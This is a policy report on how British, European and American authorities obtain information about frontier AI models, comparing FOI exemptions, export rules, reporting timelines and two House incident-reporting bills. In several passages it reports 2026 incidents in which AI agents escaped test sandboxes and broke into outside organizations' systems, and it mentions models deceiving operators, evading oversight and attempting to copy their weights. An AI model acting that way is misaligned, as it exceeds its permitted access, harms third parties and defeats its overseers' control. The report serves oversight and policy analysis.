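If the exemption covers internal testing, the EU will have the strongest information powers of any government discussed here but may be unable to use them on models that developers are still testing. The American state laws are weaker but explicitly cover internal use.

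### How Britain gets access without a legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It can't require a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or report an accident. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI signed legally nonbinding memoranda with the British government that mention work with the institute. The detailed terms on which the institute tests models are mostly private.

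In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given the institute access to models before release, despite promises at a summit the previous November. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

Companies have reasons to cooperate with the British institute. It employs researchers whom developers respect, can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking, and has no power to punish a company for a bad result. CAISI shares a department with the export-control officials at BIS, so a developer may find it easier to show an alarming test result to the British institute than to CAISI.

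The British approach works better for testing models than for learning about accidents, because testers can find out what a model does but must rely on the company to tell them about past incidents, such as a model's escape. Other British regulators have powers that could help in particular cases. For example, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can demand answers from a developer whose agents have exposed personal data. No British regulator has a general power to ask about frontier models' capabilities.

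#### Britain's freedom of information exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 normally gives the government 20 working days to answer a request. Several exemptions could protect what the institute holds:

| Section | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Information received in confidence, if releasing it would let someone sue | Only indirectly |
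| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
| 24 | National security | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about intelligence agencies such as GCHQ | No |
| 27 | International relations, including another government's confidences | Yes |

Section 41 is the most useful to a developer. It applies if the information is genuinely confidential, the institute received it on that understanding, and the company could win a lawsuit over its release. A court deciding that lawsuit would consider the public interest, so the table describes the override as indirect.

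The exemption covers only what the institute obtained from someone else. It doesn't cover the results of tests run by the institute's own staff. To withhold them, the institute would probably need to rely on section 43 or 24 and weigh the public interest in releasing them. American officials have a similar problem with FOIA's Exemption 4.

### What developers may show foreign governments

A developer in California that wants Britain or the EU to examine its unreleased model has to consider American law. The answer depends on what it plans to share:

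| What the developer shares | Likely position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| A test score or a plain account of an incident | Generally unrestricted |
| A software flaw and how to fix it | Generally allowed, with exceptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks |
| Remote use of the model | Usually not an export of the model, unless BIS orders otherwise |
| Model weights or training code | May need a license |
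| Details of a biological or nuclear weapon in the model's answers | Possibly restricted or secret |

Export controls mainly cover technology needed to build or operate a controlled product. Knowing that a model succeeded in six of ten simulated attacks doesn't enable anyone to build the model. BIS has long advised that letting a customer use software over the internet is generally not an export of the software. UK AISI can therefore do much of its work remotely, without receiving the weights.

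If a foreign government needs the weights themselves, a developer may be able to send them under an exception in BIS's rules for some exports to the national governments of close allies, including Britain. The European Commission might not qualify because it is not a national government. BIS can also remove these options by writing to a single company. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a developer can't assume that remote testing will stay legal.

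Another uncertainty is whether the secret framework under Executive Order 14409 bars sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. The order itself contains no such ban. But if the framework treats a foreign testing institute as one of the "trusted partners" that the government and the developer choose together, American officials could exclude the institute. A developer that shared the model anyway would break a voluntary arrangement. Doing so carries no penalty in itself but could lead to another export order.

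The two systems could then conflict. If the AI Office demanded access to a model under Article 92 and BIS forbade the developer to let foreigners use it, the developer would risk a European fine by obeying BIS and American penalties by obeying the Commission. It could ask BIS for a license and the Commission for more time, but neither has to agree. Withdrawing the model from Europe would reduce the conflict but lose the developer many customers, and it might not end an investigation into past conduct.

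A developer needs permission to pass on a classified test result that the American government produced. CAISI's staff need legal authority or the developer's consent to send that developer's secrets abroad. CAISI and UK AISI cooperated within these limits when they assessed Kimi K3 together, but that is a Chinese model, so they had no American developer's secrets to protect.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that adequately protects it. With such an agreement, American officials might learn about an accident at a California company from the Commission before they learn about it from the company.

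BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a standing authorization for named allied institutes. The authorization could cover test results, incident reports and remote access, but still require a license for weights and training code. Developers would then know in advance what they could show an ally after an incident, when there may be no time to apply for a license.

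## How much time each legal step costs

Legal restraints add the most time when an agency wants to send the same questions to a whole industry. They matter less when one company has a worrying result and nobody outside knows to ask about it. In the 2026 incidents, most of the delay came before officials had heard of a problem.

### The earliest day a government could know

Suppose a developer's internal tests show on Monday, December 7, 2026, that an unreleased model is much better than expected at speeding up AI research. Officials would want to know quickly, because the company could use the model to build a stronger one sooner, leaving less time to prepare. In the table, December 7 is day 0, and routes that begin with a question are timed as if an official happened to start work that day.

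| Route | Earliest day | Set by law | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Day 1 (December 8) | Nothing | The company is candid |
| Existing testing agreement | Day 14 (December 21) | Nothing | The developer hands over the model at once, and testing takes two weeks |
| DPA subpoena to one company | Day 37 (January 13, 2027) | No fixed period | A week to write, 30 days to answer, and Congress renews the DPA |
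| Commission request | Day 37 (January 13) | No fixed period | A week to write, 30 days to answer, and the AI Act covers the model |
| California incident report | Never | 15 days, but only for an incident | Nothing |
| California internal-use summary | By day 90 (March 7) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The company uses the three-month schedule and sees a catastrophic risk |
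| Cleared questionnaire to eight companies | Day 141 (April 27) | 90 days of public comment and 30 days to answer | 21 days of paperwork, and OIRA decides as soon as comments close |
| New federal reporting rule | After day 448 (February 28, 2028) | No fixed total | BIS works no faster than last time |

The two fastest routes rely on the company. A testing agreement tied to a model's release may never produce the warning, because a developer can use a model for research without releasing it. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach as an internal prototype that it never meant to release.

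A subpoena or Commission request produces the full result by day 37 only if someone makes the request at the start. If the first hint were a vague line in a system card published six weeks later, the full result would arrive on day 79.

California's incident deadline would never start, because a model that is unexpectedly good at research doesn't fit any of the incident categories that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. The internal-use summary is the closest thing to an existing American duty to report such a model, but it would apply only if the company sees a catastrophic risk in faster research.

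Legally required steps take 120 of the questionnaire's 141 days. OIRA could add 30 more by using all the time it is allowed, bringing the total to the 171 days in the earlier example of eight developers. If a generic clearance were already in place, answers could arrive on day 44.

The figure for a new rule comes from BIS's last attempt. BIS took 317 days from President Biden's order to publish its proposal, and the rule was still not final 131 days later, when President Trump revoked the order. Even if that rule were in force today, the developer would next file on January 15, and its answers to BIS's questions would be due on February 14, day 69. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and recommended ad hoc reports between the filing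 dates.

### When governments learned of the 2026 incidents

In each of the incidents below, agents built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission.

| Incident | Began | Developer identified it | Became public | How governments learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | May 26 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face) and July 21 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face told law enforcement by July 16 |
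| OpenAI: German website | May | Not public | Early September, through Reuters | Not public |
| Anthropic: three organizations | April | July 24 | July 30 | No earlier report to a government is public |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | After the July review | After July 30 | Not public |

The first row starts with the day an agent first gained unintended internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, five days later, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could not yet tell the authorities whose agents were responsible.

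Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, the company realized this only after Hugging Face's July 16 post. OpenAI's own timeline gives July 20. The company said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. If Reuters's sources are right, OpenAI waited five days before telling the public.

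Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by July 23, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). A spokesperson said in a statement that OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The dates of the briefing and of those contacts aren't public.

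Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It began the search on July 23 and found all three the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 27 it tried to notify the affected organizations, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. The post doesn't mention a report to a government. Senior European Commission officials commented on July 31, the day after the post was published, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). This report's only source for the fourth incident is an anonymous summary, 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, which also says that Anthropic initially missed it.

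EU law imposes a duty to report AI incidents, but its scope is unclear. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI had sent by early September. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

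These episodes suggest that several figures in the first table are optimistic:

- Phone call. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave House committee staff classified briefings on their advanced models in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). That was 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, although some government testers had seen the model earlier.
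- Subpoena. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI one in late August, about five weeks after the company's disclosure. The table allows one week.
- Commission request. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the AI Office's requests to both companies on October 14, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office had first judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article.

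### What caused the delays

The longest delays occurred because companies didn't notice or understand what their agents were doing. At OpenAI, 55 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. An internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant it was. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At Anthropic, at least 85 days passed between the earliest of the three incidents and their discovery, and the search that found them took two days.

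A reporting deadline counted from when a company discovers a serious incident would have done little about this. OpenAI went public a day after the discovery date in its own timeline, and California's 15-day deadline, if it had applied, would not have fallen until August 4. An earlier starting point could have made a difference. If OpenAI had been required to report forbidden internet access within 72 hours of any employee seeing it, officials would have heard by about June 3, more than five weeks before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

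#### No duty to report

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, the clearest delay of this kind. In the United States, Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, and Mills reports that the framework under Executive Order 14409 has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. Officials didn't let companies photograph the framework's final text at the August meeting, so some companies are relying on memory to follow it.

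#### Small staffs and budgets

CAISI has about $15 million this year, including a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

A larger staff would not have revealed the 2026 breaches sooner, because CAISI had no reports to read. Staff size would matter a great deal if reports started to arrive. One analyst checking 20 episodes a day would need four years to get through 20,000 of those that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September.

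CAISI has weaknesses besides funding. Transformer points out that nobody in government or at the companies has to listen to it, and that it was only peripherally involved in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Even if CAISI learned of the AI research result on day 1, the officials who could act on it might not hear about it or care.

#### Companies' incentives

OpenAI disclosed a lot about the Hugging Face breach, but it controlled what outsiders could examine. It let METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their report therefore could not explain why OpenAI took so long to react.

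A week after the disclosure, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). An executive in that position has a reason not to volunteer more bad news than necessary.

The developer has less incentive to disclose the AI research result, which is commercially valuable and could lead to calls for a slowdown. Hugging Face could detect a break-in and call the authorities, but no victim would report a model that speeds up research inside its own developer. Unless the company or one of its employees speaks up, a government may learn of the result only when the next model is surprisingly strong.

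### What people name as the main obstacle

Most of the officials, developers and researchers who have commented point to weak reporting duties:

- Officials. At the August 10 hearing where California confirmed that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law at all.
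- Developers. OpenAI's request for a broader California law made it the first major developer to ask for changes to that law, according to Constantin.
- Researchers. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less adequate as transparency costs companies more, and want officials to prepare a plan for mandatory sharing. The California report led by Singer, which Ziosi co-wrote, says the state still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

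None of these sources blames the Paperwork Reduction Act or trade secret law for the delays in 2026. That fits the chronology but is only moderately strong evidence that those laws weren't responsible. The California officials were discussing a state law, to which the federal paperwork rules don't apply. OpenAI has an interest in how California defines an incident, and Egan and colleagues made their forecast in 2025, before any of these breaches.

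Abandoned questionnaires also leave no public record. The Government Accountability Office could ask BIS, CAISI and the FTC how many questions for AI developers they have dropped since 2023, and why.

### The case for keeping the restraints

Rules that slow officials down also protect companies. Public notice of a questionnaire lets outsiders see whether it unfairly targets one company. Secrecy laws deter officials from passing a developer's methods to a favored rival, and limits on how officials can use a company's answers make it harder to punish the company for being honest.

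Developers have some reason to want this protection. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer says observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. It also describes the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little.

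A developer that trusts the rules may share information sooner. If BIS and the developer spent a week agreeing on confidentiality terms and the developer then volunteered its result, officials would have it on day 8, 29 days sooner than with a subpoena. The developer would probably also be more willing to explain what the result means.

The risk of a hostile White House is a good argument for secrecy rules but a weaker one for slow clearance. The Trade Secrets Act and section 705(d) of the DPA restrict what officials can do with developers' answers but don't delay the questions. The Paperwork Reduction Act does delay them, but it offers little protection against a hostile White House, because OIRA, which decides which questions to approve, is part of the White House. Congress could therefore shorten clearance for AI questionnaires and leave the secrecy rules as they are.

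Nobody has measured how much trust speeds up disclosure. Britain's institute can't punish developers, and Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents on their recent models, credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But the British institute also has far more staff, and CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't publish. Harsh treatment didn't stop Anthropic from disclosing its three incidents within two months of the June restrictions, although it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

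## Writing a federal reporting law

Congress could replace much of this patchwork with one statute that requires developers to report dangers and specifies what officials may do with the reports. Two House bills are attempts to do this. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* on June 25, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23, 2026, which would also require audits.

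LegiScan's bill-tracking pages, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026), show that both bills are still in committee. Each will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | In committee | Make developers report incidents and dangerous capabilities |
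| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee | Require incident reports, internal-use summaries and audits |
| Great American AI Act (GAAIA) | Discussion draft from June, never introduced | Similar duties, among many other provisions |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House Science Committee marked it up in June | Put CAISI's existing work into law |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | House bill | Create a voluntary reporting program |
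| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, under revision | Make outside evaluators report imminent dangers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | October policy proposal | Make developers disclose how they use AI to build new models |
| Dario Amodei's outline | Essay of November 30 | Set five principles for a law |

GAAIA also came from Obernolte and Trahan. Transformer reports that it was left with almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its clause overriding state laws was too broad for most Democrats. Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces. The FRONTIER Act is one of those pieces, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

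The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI, but would leave the center's work roughly unchanged. H.R. 9333 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology collect reports of AI flaws in a national database, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would do little to get information from a company that prefers to stay silent.

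The state laws may never require a report on a model that speeds up AI research. The October framework is the most specific response to this gap. It would give the government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing the frontier. Incident reporting is not one of the five. Embedded evaluators would probably see incidents, but a law based on these principles would still have to specify what the evaluators must tell the government.

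Anthropic's earlier draft shows why that detail matters. It would require evaluators who find an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

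Members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but a bill would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for light-touch regulation. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A narrow reporting law may therefore be more likely to pass than a broad one.

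### How the two bills differ

| Clause | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Developers that Commerce designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| What they report without an incident | Dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic risks from internal use, usually every three months |
| Deadline for incidents | 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at risk |
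| Follow-up power | Further reports, records and subpoenas | New questions by regulation, and extra audits |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | No exemption | No exemption |
| FOIA | Exempts everything developers submit | Exempts audit material |
| Use against the developer | Restricted | Not restricted |
| Sharing | Other federal agencies | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
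| Expiry | None | None |

#### Who must report

A reporting threshold based on computing power is easy to check but can miss a dangerous model. One based on capability tracks the danger more closely, but a developer may not know that its model has crossed the threshold until after testing.

The FRONTIER Act uses computing power to determine which developers must file incident reports. Developers must submit internal-use summaries only if, in the previous three years, they also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A lab that spends billions but sells nothing would therefore not have to submit summaries, even though it uses its models only internally.

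Moran's bill would give Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models that meet them. Congress should require Commerce to designate models by description, so that a new internal model is covered as soon as it fits. If Commerce designated models by name, a new one wouldn't be covered until officials had heard of it, which would defeat the purpose of requiring reports.

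#### What triggers a report

The reporting triggers in Moran's bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because they include a model's attempts to get unauthorized access to systems. The bill exempts behavior that a test was designed to provoke, but that exemption probably wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would escape.

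The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident includes "loss of control" of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off.

The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers near misses, in which only luck prevented an incident. For example, a developer would have to report that a model tried to copy its weights to an outside server and failed only because the server was down. If the developer's own safeguards stopped the model, the near-miss rule would not apply, although the developer might still have to report the attempt itself.

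Two of Moran's triggers need rewriting. One covers models that can speed up or automate AI research, but only if they show this ability "when unprompted". Researchers usually find out what a model can do by giving it a task. The developer in the earlier example, whose tests on December 7 reveal such a model, could say it had nothing to report because it had prompted the model. Without those two words, the bill would require a report by December 14, provided the developer believed the ability could have serious implications for security.

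The trigger for evading oversight, by contrast, sets no minimum severity, so a developer could have to file a report within seven days because a model deceived its operator about a trivial task. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of problematic episodes in September. Developers could instead send a monthly count of minor episodes and report promptly only those that affected outsiders, defeated a security control or revealed a new danger.

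#### When the deadline starts

GAAIA would have allowed 15 days for an incident report, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours, but when the reporting period begins matters more than its length.

For the Hugging Face breach, the clock could have started when an OpenAI team first saw forbidden activity (taken here as May 31) or when the company says it linked its agents to the breach. Reports would then have been due on these dates:

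| Deadline | If it starts on May 31 | If it starts on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | June 3 | July 23 |
| 7 days | June 7 | July 27 |
| 15 days | June 15 | August 4 |

Starting the clock in May gains 50 days, compared with 12 from shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Both House bills start the clock when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, which is better than waiting for certainty, but neither specifies whose belief counts. A court might attribute the team's knowledge to the company, and the company might reply that the team didn't understand what it had seen. Congress could start the clock when any employee responsible for testing, security or safety sees the activity.

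#### Follow-up questions and paperwork

A report written within three days will leave a lot out. Moran's bill requires developers to send more information as they learn it, and lets Commerce subpoena records and witnesses to enforce the reporting duty. But if a company has reported an escape and truthfully said it doesn't know the cause, it could argue that a demand for its training code goes beyond enforcing that duty. The bill should add a power to investigate causes.

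The FRONTIER Act relies more on auditors. After an incident, Commerce could order an extra assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, and Commerce could read the full results. Such an assessment might reveal more than a subpoena, but it would take longer and not cover smaller companies.

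Neither bill exempts Commerce's forms from clearance under the PRA, so developers might be able to ignore questions that Commerce adds without clearance. Congress avoided this problem in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks and exempts the reporting system from the PRA's main clearance steps.

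Even with that exemption, the responsible agency took more than two years just to propose the necessary regulation. An AI law could avoid such a wait by itself listing what the initial report must contain: what happened, when, which model and outside systems were involved, whether the danger continues, and whom to call. Developers could then start reporting 30 days after the law passed, while Commerce worked on the details.

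### One clause, word by word

Small differences in wording decide who can see a report and what they can do with it. A reporting law could include this clause:

> The Secretary shall withhold from the public, under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, information that a developer submits under this Act. No State or local records law applies to that information. The Secretary may share it with a federal agency, or with a foreign agency on a published list, if the agency accepts the limits in this clause. No government may use it to penalize the developer that submitted it, except for a false, late or missing report.

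| Change in wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "shall withhold" to "may withhold" | Commerce could release a report to embarrass a company |
| "section 552(b)(3)" to "section 552" | A requester could argue that Exemption 3 doesn't apply |
| "information" to "reports" | Answers given in a follow-up call might lose protection |
| "this Act" to "this section" | Reports required by other sections would lose protection |
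| Removing the foreign agencies | Sending a trade secret to Britain's institute could require the company's consent |
| "penalize" to "regulate" | BIS might be unable to restrict a dangerous model |
| "that developer" to "anyone" | A thief who stole the weights might claim protection |

The FRONTIER Act's FOIA exemption has two weaknesses. It refers to section 552 without citing the paragraph that contains Exemption 3. It also covers only material submitted under "this section", which deals with audits, so it leaves out the incident reports and internal-use summaries, which come under a different section.

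The government could still try to withhold the reports by arguing that a new law can override the 2009 requirement to cite Exemption 3, since the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress can't bind a later one. It could also claim Exemption 4, though that may not cover accident reports. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

Moran's bill cites the exemption correctly and covers everything developers submit. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Taken alone, this bar could stop officials from restricting a model after its developer reports that it can disable a power grid.

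Another sentence prevents that result but goes far in the other direction by allowing any agency to use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. BIS could therefore answer a report with an export order like the one against Anthropic in June, and the company would have to persuade a judge that the order was regulation rather than mitigation. A ban on penalties would be clearer because it would protect the company from being punished for reporting honestly while leaving officials free to deal with the danger.

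The bill also protects only the developer that filed the report. A prosecutor might use the report against the engineer whose mistake caused the incident, so that engineer has a reason to leave things out. Congress could extend the protection to employees who help prepare a report, except those who deliberately broke the law.

### Sharing, state laws and expiry

The AI Incident Reporting Act lets Commerce pass reports to other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and holds those agencies to the same limits. It doesn't mention foreign governments. In his essay, Amodei applauds White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. Officials could use such a hotline for general warnings that reveal no company's secrets.

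The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to any state attorney general who signs up, but it doesn't exempt those copies from state public records laws. California's exemption protects reports filed under California's own law and might not cover federal ones. A journalist could request a copy from whichever state had the weakest protection.

The FRONTIER Act also bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports. The word "new" might exempt the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reads the bill as overriding all three. If Hashim is right, state reporting could stop months before federal reporting began. For example, if the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the ban would apply immediately, but Commerce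 would have until August 28 to open a channel for federal reports. Congress should keep the state duties in force until that channel works.

Amodei now argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum. "States should be free to go further in most areas," he writes (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the three states' frontier laws. After criticism, the company said its language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Hashim.

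GAAIA's transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years. Neither House bill has an expiry date. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit rules that may have become outdated, but the rules lapse if Congress doesn't renew them in time, as has happened repeatedly with the DPA and CISA 2015. If Congress will only pass a law with an expiry date, the secrecy clause should continue to protect reports that companies have already filed after the law expires.

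### Objections to a reporting law

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The fear is that leading companies will write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Karpf (2026) favors regulation but distrusts Amodei, asking in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether an industry should police itself, particularly at the suggestion of the company that is winning the race.

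Anthropic's draft gives both critics some support. Under it, developers could pay their own evaluators, who would need no license and could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

A duty to report accidents would do little to keep rivals out of the market, because a developer spends little on complying when nothing goes wrong. The known escapes in 2026 also happened at large developers, including Anthropic. The objection that regulation shuts out competitors is stronger against licenses and limits on training. Congress could pass a reporting law separately so that a dispute over those measures doesn't delay it.

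#### Burden on small developers

Sacks also objects that Anthropic's draft covers models above 10^25 operations and would eventually include much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He concedes that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

This is a good reason to reserve audits and regular summaries for large companies, as the FRONTIER Act does, but a weaker reason to excuse a small company from reporting that its AI agents broke into a hospital. A startup can fill in a one-page form, and the harm to patients doesn't depend on the company's revenue. Fines could vary with the company's size.

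#### Secrets in one place

A federal office that collected reports of every developer's incidents and weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. In 2015, the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management.

The FRONTIER Act gives access only to officials who need to know, and Moran's bill requires the Commerce Department to write procedures for protecting sensitive material. Neither prohibits Commerce from collecting the most valuable secrets. A better law would bar routine collection of those secrets and set a deadline for deleting details about flaws after developers have fixed them. Some risk would remain, because even short reports from five companies could show a spy which company to attack.

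#### Political misuse

An administration could use reports to punish a company it dislikes. Moran's bill would make this harder by requiring Commerce to inform congressional leaders of both parties within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The opposition party would then know what the company had reported, but a member of Congress could leak it.

The FRONTIER Act limits what the administration can do after it reads a report. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce would have to use the bill's own procedure:

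1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it with new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court.

Neither the President nor any agency could use another law to restrict a model on the same ground, but they could still cite a different ground, such as foreign policy. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. Forty-five days is a long time in this industry, and Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial". Allowing a judge to review a provisional order within a week would be a better safeguard.

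#### Thresholds that go out of date

If better methods cut the computing power needed for a particular capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year could be matched next year with about 7 × 10^25. The new model would not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition. The bill directs Commerce to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider such improvements, but lets it only raise the threshold. Raising it would help small developers but would not address a dangerous model below it.

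July bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that can perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This definition should take longer to become outdated, but "serious risk" is too vague for a developer to be sure whether it is covered.

Congress could combine the two approaches by automatically covering any developer that exceeded a fixed amount of computing power or whose model met a published capability test. Commerce could raise or lower each threshold every six months. A developer below both thresholds would still have to report if its model escaped its control and got into someone else's computers, because that incident would show that the model can cause harm.
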